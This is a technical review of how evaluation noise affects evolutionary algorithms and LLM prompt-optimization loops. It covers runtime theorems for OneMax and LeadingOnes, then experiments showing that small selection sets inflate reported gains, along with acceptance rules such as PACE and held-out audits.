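Analyses of search over strings of bits address a different form of the same question, which is how much noise an algorithm can tolerate before its running time becomes super-polynomial, growing faster than any fixed power of the string's length n. The usual algorithm is the (1+1) EA, which creates an offspring by flipping each bit of the parent with a small probability, typically 1/n, and keeps the offspring if it scores at least as well as the parent.

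Most of this work uses two test problems. OneMax counts the ones in a bit string, while LeadingOnes counts only the ones before the first zero. In the simplest noise model, the algorithm sometimes receives the score of the string with one random bit flipped. The table gives the highest probability of such a flip at which theorems guarantee a polynomial running time.

| Problem | Parent re-scored | Old score kept |
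|---|---|---|
| OneMax | of order log(n)/n | almost any probability below 1 |
| LeadingOnes | of order log(n)/n² | any constant below 1 |

For strings of 1,000 bits, log(n)/n is about 0.7%, and log(n)/n² is about seven in a million. These are orders of magnitude and not exact limits, but they show how little noise the re-scoring algorithm can withstand. Droste proved the limit for OneMax in 2004, and Sudholt the one for LeadingOnes in 2021. Qian, Yu and Zhou (2013), in *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments*, proved the far more generous result for OneMax with kept scores. Antipov and Doerr (2025), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, did the same for LeadingOnes. If the noise strikes with probability q and each mutation flips exactly one bit, they show that the expected number of generations is at most

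(1 + q)·n² / (1 − q)² + 3q / (2(1 − q))

The bound is n² without noise and about 6n² when half of all evaluations are faulty.

For example, if q is one half and a string of 100 bits begins with 90 ones and then two zeros, the algorithm overrates the string only when noise flips bit 91, which raises the score from 90 to 91. This happens in one evaluation out of 200. The algorithm then rejects everything that scores below 91, but a string that truly scores 91 is only one flip away, and the algorithm produces it and scores it correctly in at least one generation out of 200. The wait is long, but the mistake is so rare that these waits add, on average, only about one generation for each generation spent with a correct score.

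Re-scoring prevents this wait but makes a worse mistake possible. The parent is now scored again in every generation, and each time the noise may flip one of its 90 leading ones. If it flips bit 30, the parent's score drops to 29, and the algorithm will accept an offspring that has really lost bit 50 and scores 49. With q at one half, such a mistake happens in at least one generation out of ten and destroys about 30 of the 90 leading ones on average. A real improvement requires a flip of bit 91, which happens in one generation out of a hundred, so the search loses ground much faster than it can gain it.

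Antipov and Doerr's experiments showed the same contrast. The noise flipped each bit independently, and at its highest level it altered at least one bit in about 63% of evaluations. With re-scoring, the best 512-bit string found before time ran out began with a run of ones that covered, on average, less than 10% of its length. Without re-scoring, the algorithm reached the optimum in all but one run, with 128 runs for each string length.

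The exception was a run with 256 bits, in which the algorithm kept a parent whose score rested on three bits that were really zeros. Correcting all three together takes on the order of n³ generations, and the run needed 9.1 million generations, more than the 6.6 million allotted. Antipov and Doerr's proof for this kind of noise requires the noise to be weaker than the mutation, so that the algorithm is more likely to repair a false score than to make it worse. The experiment did not meet this condition, which suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary.

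The argument fails when no candidate within easy reach has a true score equal to the mistaken one. With normally distributed noise, a string of 100 bits could receive a OneMax score of 104, above the maximum true score of 100. Only another lucky score can then displace it. Antipov and Doerr themselves mention a case where re-scoring is essential. An ant-colony algorithm, which imitates the way ants reinforce trails, had to find the shortest path through a network with random travel times. Theorists proved that it essentially can't solve this problem if it keeps old scores, but handles the randomness well if it re-scores.

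Keeping a parent's score can delay the search for a long time if that score is too high, while re-scoring the parent can cause a decline if the new score is too low. Keeping the score is therefore better when harmful mutations are common and the search can soon find a solution whose true quality matches the mistaken score, but re-scoring is better when a single extreme error could block the search permanently.

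Qian and colleagues examined whether a margin could make re-scoring safe on OneMax. A single flipped bit changes each score by at most one, so an offspring that is truly worse can appear better by at most one. They compared three rules:

- A required margin of 1 still lets some of these false improvements through. The algorithm provably tolerates noise in at least 18% of evaluations.
- A margin of 2 excludes them all, and the algorithm then tolerates noise in almost every evaluation. It also rejects correctly measured improvements of one bit, so it can get stuck one bit short of the optimum if there is no noise at all.
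- A smooth threshold accepts an apparent gain of 1 with probability 1/(5n) and any larger gain always. The running time is then polynomial at every noise probability, although the proven bound, of order n⁸, is too weak to promise a fast search.

### Discarding parents and adding offspring

Some algorithms discard the parent after each generation and choose the next parent only from its offspring, so a lucky score lasts only one generation. The search can lose its best candidate this way, but that risk is small if the parent has enough offspring.

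In *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise*, Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova (2024) studied OneMax with noise that flips each bit independently and can affect a constant fraction of evaluations. They proved that this noise doesn't change the order of the algorithm's running time once the number of offspring per generation is at least some constant times log(n). When the number of offspring is of order log(n), the algorithm needs on the order of n·log(n) evaluations in total, as the (1+1) EA does without noise. Both results hold whether the algorithm discards its parent or keeps and re-scores it.

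The two algorithms behave alike because about 37% of offspring are exact copies of the parent. Near the optimum most bits are ones, so noise usually lowers a score, and the main danger is that a good string scores too low and the algorithm drops it. Having several copies makes that unlikely. With ten offspring and noise in a fifth of evaluations, there is about a 97% chance that at least one exact copy is scored without noise.

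An earlier theorem by Gießen and Kötzing required more than 165,000 offspring per generation for strings of 1,000 bits. *Larger Offspring Populations Help the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm to Overcome the Noise* (Ivanova, Antipov and Doerr, 2023) reports experiments in which about ten offspring per generation were enough for strings of 1,024 bits when noise affected 6% of evaluations. Repeated scoring can also make the (1+1) EA robust, but Antipov and colleagues note that the proofs often require more than n³ repeats per candidate for n-bit strings. Taking the median of the repeats instead of the mean can reduce this to the order of log(n) if the noise isn't too strong, because a few extreme scores barely affect a median.

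Much less is known about populations that keep old scores under normally distributed noise. Lengler and Ravi (2026), in *Runtime Analysis of the (μ+1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model*, study a strategy that keeps μ candidates (μ is now the number of candidates, not the average effect of a rewrite). At each step, the strategy creates one offspring from a randomly chosen candidate, then removes the worst-scoring of the μ + 1. An offspring's quality is its parent's quality plus a normally distributed change with mean −δ and standard deviation 1. The distribution of this change doesn't depend on the parent's quality, so the model describes steady progress far from an optimum, which may fairly describe tuning a machine-learning system.

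Lengler and Ravi's theorems cover only the case without noise. Their results suggest that in this case a single candidate works best, and that a population of 100 progresses only about 5% as fast per offspring. A larger population uses most of its evaluations on the offspring of weaker candidates, and these offspring rarely surpass the best candidate.

The results changed when Lengler and Ravi simulated normal noise with δ = 5, where only one offspring in about 3.5 million is better than its parent. With a noise standard deviation of 2, small populations progressed several orders of magnitude more slowly than without noise, while large ones slowed much less. The best population size was greater than one and increased with the noise. A single score has a reliability of only 20% at this noise level, so shrinkage implies that an offspring whose score equals its parent's true quality is on average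 4 units worse than the parent. They leave open whether the best size stays above one in the long run or only appears to in simulations of limited length.

### What makes noise harmless

Noise affects selection only when it changes the order of the candidates. According to a theorem cited by Antipov and colleagues, the re-scoring (1+1) EA runs in polynomial time on OneMax under any form of noise if the probability of reversing a comparison is at most of order log(n)/n.

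Normal noise goes from harmless to harmful abruptly as its standard deviation grows. With strings of 1,000 bits, a standard deviation of up to about a fifth of a bit leaves the order of the running time unchanged. At a standard deviation of one bit, the smallest real difference between two scores, the running time becomes exponential in the length of the string. The harm therefore depends largely on how big the noise is relative to the real differences between scores. On the sphere function, a noise level that makes no visible difference at the start of a run can stop it later, because the real differences between candidates have shrunk.

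The share of harmful mutations also matters. When improvements are as common as harmful changes, wrong decisions mostly cancel out. Near an optimum, almost every change is harmful, so a search that accepts changes at random steadily loses fitness. This is why a margin helps most in the late stages, and why the re-scoring (1+1) EA fails even on problems as easy as OneMax.

Averaging and re-scoring don't remove judge bias. Some theorists have studied a purely random form of this bias, called frozen noise, in which each candidate receives one random error and keeps it for the whole run. Antipov and colleagues report that under frozen noise the (1+1) EA and its version with many offspring are inefficient, but the version that discards its parent every generation remains efficient. In that version, a wrongly favoured candidate can't hold its place, even though re-scoring it would give the same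 wrong result.

Noise can even speed up a search if exact scores lead it in the wrong direction. Qian and colleagues analysed a trap problem in which strings score higher the more zeros they contain, except that the string of all ones has the highest score. Exact selection pushes the search away from that string, and the expected running time is of order nⁿ for strings of length n. Noise sometimes lets the search move towards it, and Qian and colleagues proved that this can shorten the expected time. They also tested five-bit problems with an adjustable gap of low scores in front of the optimum. Noise delayed the search most when the gap was narrow, and had little effect or helped when it was wide.

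## How far LLM self-improvement loops overstate their gains when answers can be checked

Hu and Tang used fresh questions with known answers to measure how far self-improvement loops overstate their gains, and whether stricter acceptance rules help. Accuracy on several hundred such questions gives a close estimate of the true quality of a set of instructions to an LLM, though not the exact value that theorists have for candidates on a test function such as the sphere. A program marked every answer, so no LLM judge could add its own bias.

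### The experiment

The loops work on three tasks. In TREC, a model sorts questions into 50 categories by the kind of answer they ask for, such as a date or a person's name. In Banking77, it sorts messages from bank customers into 77 categories. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems.

Each loop starts with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In every generation, an LLM reads the current instruction, a description of the task and four questions that the answering model got wrong with that instruction, then writes four new versions. The loop scores them on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items and replaces the current instruction with the best new version if that version scores higher, a rule known as greedy acceptance. It uses the same selection set for all 20 generations. In most runs, the same model answers the questions and rewrites the instruction.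 That model is Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

Hu and Tang measured accuracy outside the loop, on 600 held-out items. An instruction's inflation is its score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy. A gain is overstated by the final instruction's inflation minus the starting instruction's. Subtracting the starting instruction's inflation matters when the selection set has 16 items, because each item is worth 6.25 points and the starting instruction may also score much too high or too low.

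The noise in a measured gain comes from the items on which exactly one of the two instructions leads to a right answer. On n fresh items, the gain has a standard deviation of

e = √((q − Δ²) / n)

where q is the share of such items and Δ is the true gain. If two equally good instructions differ on 20% of items, e is about 11 points with 16 items and 2.8 points with 256.

### Most rewrites made the instruction worse

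In exploratory runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out items, including those the loop rejected. On TREC, between 75 and 100% of the first generation's rewrites improved on the starting sentence, so there was a lot of room for improvement. On the other two tasks, most of the Qwen2.5 models' first-generation rewrites scored worse than the starting sentence.

After the first generation, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the task and model. The average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points, and a few lowered it drastically. Neither a proposer with 14 billion parameters nor the newer Qwen3.5-4B did much better. Noise is most dangerous to a search when, as here, few rewrites help and the average one hurts.

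### The winner's curse had about the predicted size

To check the formula for the winner's curse, Hu and Tang randomly divided the held-out items into a mock selection set and a remainder, whose scores they treated as the true scores. In each generation, they picked the rewrite with the best mock score and compared its lead over the generation's average on the two sets. They repeated this with 200 random divisions in each of nine settings, for mock sets of 8 to 256 items.

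With 16 items, the winner kept between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. The normal-distribution formula predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.064. Using the actual distribution of the rewrites' effects, which were occasionally very harmful, cut the error to 0.034. The formula's inputs came from the same data it was tested on, so this test is stronger evidence for the arithmetic of selection than for forecasts about a new loop.

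Hu and Tang ran a harder test on ordinary loops that selected rewrites using their own small sets. They took the typical effect of a rewrite from separate pilot runs and used it to predict how much a loop would overstate the gain from each rewrite it accepted in the first generation, when the selection set had not yet been reused.

| Selection items | Predicted overstatement | Observed overstatement |
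|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 64 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 256 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

These averages (in points) don't show the large prediction errors in individual settings. With 16 items, the observed overstatement on Banking77 was 12.9 points against a predicted 7.0, while for the smaller model on TREC it was 1.9 against a predicted 5.9. Each of those figures is based on only four to six accepted rewrites.

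Such a formula can also overcorrect if it treats correlated candidates as independent. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) examined pools of 105 to 111 prompts and found that each pool behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws, because the prompts tended to succeed and fail on the same items. Correcting for the full number of prompts overshot so far that it was worse than no correction. Hu and Tang's model avoids part of this problem by treating shared error separately.

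### Final scores and real gains

The exploratory work had only three runs per configuration, and the proposer's examples of failures came from the selection set, so a larger set also gave the proposer more information. Hu and Tang therefore wrote down five hypotheses and a plan for testing them before starting new runs. They drew 600 new held-out items, took the examples of failures from a separate pool of 256 items, and ran each version of the loop eight times. They wrote the analysis script ten minutes after the launch, when 16 of the 336 runs had finished, which is a small departure from strict pre-registration.

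The table gives the averages for greedy acceptance, in points. The real gain is the gain on held-out items over the starting instruction.

| Task and model | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 17.3 | 1.4 | +13.7 | +24.2 |
| TREC, 7B | 16.6 | 1.3 | +14.0 | +20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
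| GSM8K, 1.5B | 19.6 | 4.9 | +1.5 | +3.1 |

The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction in this gap was statistically significant in three of the four settings but not in the fourth, Banking77 (p = 0.058).

On TREC, the small selection set produced scores that were far too high, but the search still made the model much better. The larger set added another 6 to 10 points of real gain but required sixteen times as many evaluations. For the 7B model, 64 items were enough to gain 19.8 points, almost all of the improvement.

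The loops with 256 items also accepted more rewrites across the four settings, 150 compared with 69 for the loops with 16 items. In both cases, roughly three in ten accepted rewrites lowered held-out accuracy. With 256 items, 11% lowered it by at least 1.8 points, about the held-out set's margin of error, compared with 19% with 16 items. The larger set's advantage on TREC thus seems to come from detecting more small improvements as well as from accepting seriously harmful rewrites less often.

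On GSM8K the difference in real gain was within the noise, and no acceptance rule produced an average gain above 3.1 points. More accurate measurement can't help much when the proposer rarely writes an improvement.

Banking77 is the clearest case of a search that made no progress. With 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy barely moved. Eight new runs did not replicate the harm suggested by the exploratory runs, in which the same loop lost 5.4 points of held-out accuracy. That loss was based on three runs and was not significant. In the new runs, held-out accuracy changed by −0.6 points on average, and only half of the runs lost any.

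ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, reported that greedy acceptance made a small model worse, by up to 4.9 points, when no real improvement was available. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in their exploratory runs but not in the pre-registered ones. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) gives an example of a greedy loop that loses its early gains in later rounds. Greedy acceptance can therefore do harm, but Hu and Tang's results are evidence against this being the usual outcome.

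A loop can overstate its gains after accepting a single edit. In one of the runs by Giummarra and colleagues, SkillOpt tried 20 edits to a skill for answering questions using several texts and accepted one, which raised the selection score by 0.8 points. The edit added an instruction to include qualifiers and attached phrases in answers. On 500 held-out questions, the score fell by 6.2 points because the answers became longer and the scoring formula penalises extra words.

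A stronger proposer raised the real gains on TREC, but small selection sets still overstated them. When the 14B model wrote instructions for the 1.5B model, the real gain reached 26 points with 16 selection items and 33 with 256. With 16 items, inflation was still 22 points.

### Lock-in

Reusing the selection set can make the loop reject real improvements, an effect that the formulas for fresh scores leave out. Suppose an instruction with a true accuracy of 60% gets 13 of the 16 selection items right, a score of 81%. A later rewrite with a true accuracy of 70% would get about 11 right on average. If its successes are independent of the first instruction's, it has only about a 10% chance of getting more than 13 right, so the loop will probably reject it. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. It resembles the problem of the lucky parent in an evolution strategy.

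A rewrite can beat the incumbent more easily if it shares the incumbent's luck. Because both are versions of the same text, the rewrite may keep a phrase that happens to suit these 16 items. Lock-in is therefore weaker when rewrites inherit more of the error in the incumbent's score.

Several observations fit this account. In the loops with 16 items, the incumbent's inflation relative to the starting instruction's kept growing, from an average of 7.6 points in the first three generations to 13.6 in the last ten. With 256 items it reached only 1.7 points. With 16 items, rewrites that replaced an already selected incumbent added an average of 5.2 points of overstatement, compared with 9.7 under the formula for fresh scores. In the exploratory runs, the share of rewrites that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in the last ten. The share that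 beat it on held-out items fell less, from 50% to 16%.

That last contrast suggests that the loop was rejecting real improvements, but Hu and Tang could not establish this. Nearly all of the late rewrites that looked better on held-out items were better by less than 1.8 points, so many of them may have been no better at all. The share of rewrites that improved by more than 1.8 points on those items fell from 32% to 2.3%, about as steeply as the share that beat the incumbent on the selection set. They also did not vary how inflated the incumbent's score was on its own, so they could not isolate its effect.

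They tried the obvious remedy once, on TREC, by drawing a fresh selection set of 64 items in every generation. Over three runs, the loop accepted 33 rewrites instead of 16, and 39% of them were harmful instead of 25%. The real gain fell from 21.3 to 14.4 points. This agrees with the theory for evolution strategies, in which keeping a parent's old score can help when most changes are harmful. The evidence is thin, though, because the difference in the share of harmful rewrites was not significant, and the runs with fresh sets had fewer valid rewrites to choose from in each generation, 2.3 on average against 3.1.

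### A newer model and a good starting instruction

The starting sentences in these experiments were so bare that a first rewrite could bring a large gain. With the newer Qwen3.5-4B as both solver and proposer, the loop gained 37 to 39 points on TREC and 13 to 15 on Banking77, whatever the size of the selection set. On average, practically all of this gain came from the first of the 20 generations.

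Developers usually start with something better than one sentence. Hu and Tang therefore restarted the loop from the final instruction of an earlier run. On TREC only 5% of the rewrites now improved on the incumbent, and the average rewrite cost 14 points. On Banking77 nearly half improved on it, but only 5% did so by more than 2 points. The averages over eight runs were, in points:

| Task | Selection items | Reported gain | Real gain |
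|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | +14.8 | −1.5 |
| TREC | 256 | +6.0 | +4.6 |
| Banking77 | 16 | +11.7 | +0.2 |
| Banking77 | 256 | +3.6 | +2.0 |

With 16 items, the loop's reported gains were substantial on both tasks, but there was no real gain on either. The larger set made the reported gains more accurate and seems to have produced better instructions too. The evidence for better instructions is weaker, because Hu and Tang added four of the eight runs after seeing the results of the first four, and neither group of four showed a significant difference in real gain by itself.

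### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also tested two optimizers whose search is more complex than a loop with a single incumbent. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts, while MIPROv2 proposes a fixed set of instructions and uses a statistical model to decide which to try next. Qwen3.5-4B answered the questions and Qwen3.8-27B wrote the prompts. Both optimizers choose their final prompt by its score on a validation set, which this report calls a selection set.

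The table compares the gain in validation score with the gain on the 600 held-out items, averaged over five runs. GEPA had a budget of 2,250 metric calls, each of which scores the answer to one item.

| Optimizer and task | Validation items | Reported gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | +45.0 | +18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | +17.0 | +19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | +22.5 | +3.7 |
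| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | +4.5 | +0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | +11.2 | +5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | +12.1 | +11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | +5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GEPA's reported results were far too optimistic when it validated prompts on 16 items, but the prompts it found were no worse than those it found with 256. This is probably because scoring a prompt on 16 items used little of the budget, so GEPA accumulated a pool of 91 prompts, compared with nine when each full validation took 256 calls. The extra search roughly made up for the less accurate scores.

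MIPROv2 works from the same 16 proposed instructions whatever the size of the validation set, so a smaller set doesn't give it more instructions to choose from. On TREC, the larger set doubled its real gain and did better in all five runs. On Banking77, MIPROv2 with the 16-item set reported a 5-point gain for prompts that were slightly worse than the starting one.

The best way to split a budget between candidates and items therefore depends on how much room for improvement is left. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* reached a similar conclusion by resampling stored results. It found that almost the whole budget should go to more items when accuracy is near a task's ceiling, but that searching more candidates still helps when there is real room for improvement.

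When Hu and Tang started GEPA from its own best earlier prompt, the 16-item version reported a gain of 25.0 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77. Their formula captured how the overstatement changes with the validation set and the size of the pool, but where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. They point out that the formula ignores the fact that GEPA had already used the validation set to select its pool.

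None of this contradicts GEPA's published results. *GEPA* reports gains on separate test sets, while Hu and Tang measured only how much the validation scores that guide the search overstate performance. The original experiments also used larger validation sets, of 45 to 300 items, and the gap between validation and test scores for GEPA's prompts was smaller than earlier work on prompt optimization would suggest.

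### Stricter rules did not improve whole runs

If greedy acceptance lets through so many harmful rewrites, a stricter rule ought to help. Hu and Tang compared it with three others in the pre-registered runs:

- A McNemar test looks only at items on which exactly one of the two instructions succeeds. It accepts the rewrite if it wins significantly more of them than the incumbent does.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on one half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
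- The Bayes gate accepts the best rewrite only if its gain is still positive after shrinkage towards the typical effect of a rewrite, estimated from pilot runs.

The rules had done well on isolated decisions, which Hu and Tang tested by taking generations from the exploratory runs and drawing fresh items for each decision. With 16 items, greedy acceptance replaced the incumbent 44% of the time and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision. The Bayes gate replaced it 8% of the time and did 0.77 points better per decision. It avoided losses mainly by accepting fewer rewrites, since more than half of those it accepted were still harmful.

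Over whole runs with 16 items, the advantage disappeared. The Bayes gate ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average (95% confidence interval −4.3 to +0.1), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below. The gate did worst on GSM8K, where it ended 5.7 points below greedy acceptance and its estimate of a typical rewrite came from a single pilot run. Hu and Tang calculate that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of 3.2 points from the gate. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the gate could still help slightly in other settings.

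The McNemar test missed most of the available gain on TREC, ending 7.4 points below greedy acceptance for the 1.5B model and 12.3 points below for the 7B model. Its 16 items almost never provided enough evidence to accept a rewrite. In eight runs of 20 generations each, only two rewrites passed the test for the smaller model and one for the larger.

Hu and Tang attribute the contrast to the absence of lock-in when decisions are isolated and made on fresh items. In a whole run, the incumbent's lucky score may already make it hard to replace under greedy acceptance, which would leave a stricter rule fewer mistakes to prevent. The large early improvements on TREC probably matter too, because a rule that misses them does worse in every later generation.

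The Bayes gate also left the reported scores inflated. With 16 items, the final inflation ranged from 10.5 to 22.2 points across the four settings, similar to the inflation under greedy acceptance. The gate is calibrated for single decisions and does not remove the error that builds up as the same set is reused.

### Correcting the reported gain

A developer can estimate how large a gain luck alone would have produced by simulating a search in which no candidate is truly better than the starting one. Giummarra and colleagues did this for their runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash. They took the difference in score between the selected candidate and the starting one on each item, and shifted these differences to average zero. They then created simulated candidates by randomly flipping the signs of the differences, and kept the best of as many simulated candidates as the real search had tried.

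The simulation results help explain why GEPA's 6.0-point selection gain in mathematics largely carried over to held-out problems, while SkillOpt's equal gain did not. SkillOpt tried 20 edits on 50 items, and luck alone would typically have produced a gain of 6.2 points. GEPA fully scored only three candidates on 100 items, and luck would typically have produced a gain of 1.9 points, with a 95th percentile of 4.9. Giummarra and colleagues treat the simulation as a diagnostic, not a validated threshold, because it does not model how each candidate develops from earlier ones.

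Hu and Tang tested two direct corrections on 151 runs with 16 selection items. The real gain in these runs averaged 6.2 points. The first correction uses only the loop's own records. At each acceptance, it shrinks the winner's lead over its generation by the reliability estimated from the scores so far. The second, an audit, scores the starting instruction and the incumbent on items the loop has never used for selection.

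| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop's own report | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 64 items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The bias and the typical (root-mean-square) error are in points. Shrinkage removes nearly all of the bias on average, but in individual settings the remaining bias ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points under greedy acceptance. It corrected too much on TREC, where the early gains were large and real, and too little on the other tasks, where all candidates share the error of a reused set.

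The 64-item audit uses a tenth as many evaluations as the 1,280 that the loop uses for selection. It is also more accurate than enlarging the selection set to 64 items, which takes four times as many evaluations as the original loop and still leaves an error of 9.0 points. But the audit's error of 5.7 points is about as large as the average gain. Hu and Tang estimate that an audit would need a few hundred items to distinguish gains of a few points from zero.

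They recommend that studies publish a held-out gain and its uncertainty alongside the selection score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) addresses the related problem of reporting results after a search has reused benchmark items.

### Other models and other kinds of agent

Hu and Tang evolved only instructions, using proposers with at most 27 billion parameters, and did not test code or agents that use tools. An agent's results vary between runs, which should make the winner's curse worse if the rewrites differ in quality as much as before. A stronger proposer could offset this by producing rewrites that are better on average or easier to tell apart.

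Some evidence comes from larger proposers. Giummarra and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to write the edits, and some of their selection gains still vanished or reversed on held-out questions. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller OpenAI models in at most three rounds, on tasks that included law, mathematics and privacy. Their method returned the prompt that scored best on a validation set of 14 to 32 items. In the 17 runs that returned a rewritten prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation items and 5.2 points on test items. Validation accuracy rose in 12 of these runs, but test accuracy fell in three of the 12.

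An overstatement of 2.7 points is small next to Hu and Tang's results for sets of similar size. A search that produces at most three candidates has few chances to pick one that scored well by luck. But the validation items also served as feedback from the second round on, so GPT-5 could write rules that fitted those questions. In a separate experiment, Mitra and Mahmud deliberately supplied test questions as feedback, and test accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld the questions.

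They also counted how many individual answers changed. On a legal task with 49 test questions, the two final prompts each changed the number of correct answers by one, but 17 answers switched between right and wrong for one model and 13 for the other. If a rewrite changes the outcome on a third of the questions, the measured gain on that task's 25 validation questions has a standard deviation of nearly 12 points under Hu and Tang's formula. The measured gains on those questions were 12 and 20 points.

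## Stricter acceptance tests and audits of reported gains

PACE (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation), an acceptance rule from June 2026, requires a particular strength of evidence before it replaces the incumbent, whereas greedy acceptance does not. The amount of evidence such a rule needs helps explain Hu and Tang's finding that stricter rules did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs.

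### Testing by betting

PACE runs the incumbent and one candidate on the same items. Like the McNemar test, it uses only the items that exactly one of them gets right. It starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and, for each of these items, bets half its current wealth that the candidate got it right. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. PACE accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. If the items run out first, it rejects the candidate.

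With α = 0.05, the target is 20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, so the average wealth never exceeds 1. The wealth can then reach 20 in at most one case out of 20, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds no matter when the test stops, but checking an ordinary 5% significance test after every item would produce false alarms more than 5% of the time.

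Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so a candidate without losses needs eight. Losses on the way raise the requirement:

| Losses | Wins needed | Differing items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 11 | 13 |
| 3 | 13 | 16 |

### What a small selection set can prove

Two versions of an instruction rarely score differently on as many as eight items in a 16-item selection set. In Hu and Tang's runs, the per-item variance of a measured gain was between 0.03 and 0.2. For small gains, this variance is about the share of items on which the two versions differ, so the range corresponds to between half an item and three items out of 16.

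A rewrite that fixes 20% of cases and breaks none has a true gain of 20 points, but it has less than a 1% chance of passing a test that requires winning at least eight of 16 items. A rewrite that fixes 40% of cases and breaks none passes only 28% of the time.

More items help only if the gain is large enough. A win followed by a loss leaves PACE with 0.75 of its wealth, so its wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the differing items. If the two versions differ on 20% of all items, that requires a true gain of more than 5.2 points. A candidate that wins 60% of the differing items, a gain of 4 points, would pass less than half the time even with unlimited items. Betting a tenth of the wealth instead of half lowers the break-even share to 52.5%, but reaching a wealth of 20 then takes 32 straight wins.

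ZayxShawn acknowledges that PACE is the wrong tool when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one is worse than accepting a bad edit. For such cases, ZayxShawn suggests a higher α or a larger selection set. But a larger set isn't enough for the smallest gains when the bet is fixed at half the wealth.

### PACE's own experiments

ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In each round, a separate LLM proposed one edit to the model's prompt, and the loop reused a selection set of 40 items. Another 120 items were used only to label the accepted edits afterwards. An edit counted as false if it did not raise accuracy on those 120 items, and as harmful if it lowered it.

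In one set of GSM8K runs, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was a large and known improvement. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Model and rule | Edits accepted | False | Harmful | Real gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 |
| 1.5B, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 |
| 3B, greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 |
| 3B, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 |

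For the smaller model, the false edits did no lasting damage. ZayxShawn notes that the 20-point difference for the larger model is within the variation between runs, because greedy acceptance did very badly in some of them. PACE also needed about 18% fewer evaluations, since it stops as soon as the evidence is sufficient. A simpler paired test on a fixed number of items accepted the same single edit.

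Removing the instruction improved scores so much that almost any test would have detected the gain. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction, worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18, although 17% of its edits were harmful.

In other runs there was no large improvement to find, and the model's answers varied randomly. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72 to 100% were false, while PACE made fewer than one. Under greedy acceptance, the smallest model lost 4.9 points, the 1.5B model lost 3.1 on average (with a standard deviation of 7.0 between runs), and the 3B model lost nothing. A second arithmetic test and a science test gave similar results, with many false edits but little change in accuracy.

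The labels are noisy. If an edit changes the outcome on 20% of items, its measured gain on 120 items has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so an edit that truly adds 2 points would be labeled false nearly a third of the time. The experiments clearly show that greedy acceptance leads to many pointless edits, but they are weaker evidence that those edits do harm.

### What the guarantee covers

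PACE limits the chance of wrongly accepting a single candidate to α. If α is 0.05 and a loop tests 200 candidates that are no better than the incumbent, it may accept up to ten of them on average.

The limit also assumes that the loop chose the candidate without looking at its results on the test items. Hu and Tang point out that picking the best of several candidates by those results breaks this assumption. If a loop writes four useless rewrites and tests the one that did best on the same items, it passes if any of the four would have passed. The guaranteed limit on the chance of a false acceptance rises from 5% to 20%, and with 16 rewrites it rises to 80%. Dividing α by four restores the 5% limit for four rewrites, but it raises the target to 80, which takes eleven straight wins to reach. Testing the winner on fresh items also works.

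Reusing the same items over many generations is harder to correct for because the error can go either way. Lock-in can make a better rewrite lose bets it should win, and a rewrite based on feedback from the same items can win bets without being better on new ones. ZayxShawn claims no theoretical guarantee against either error and relies on the experiments.

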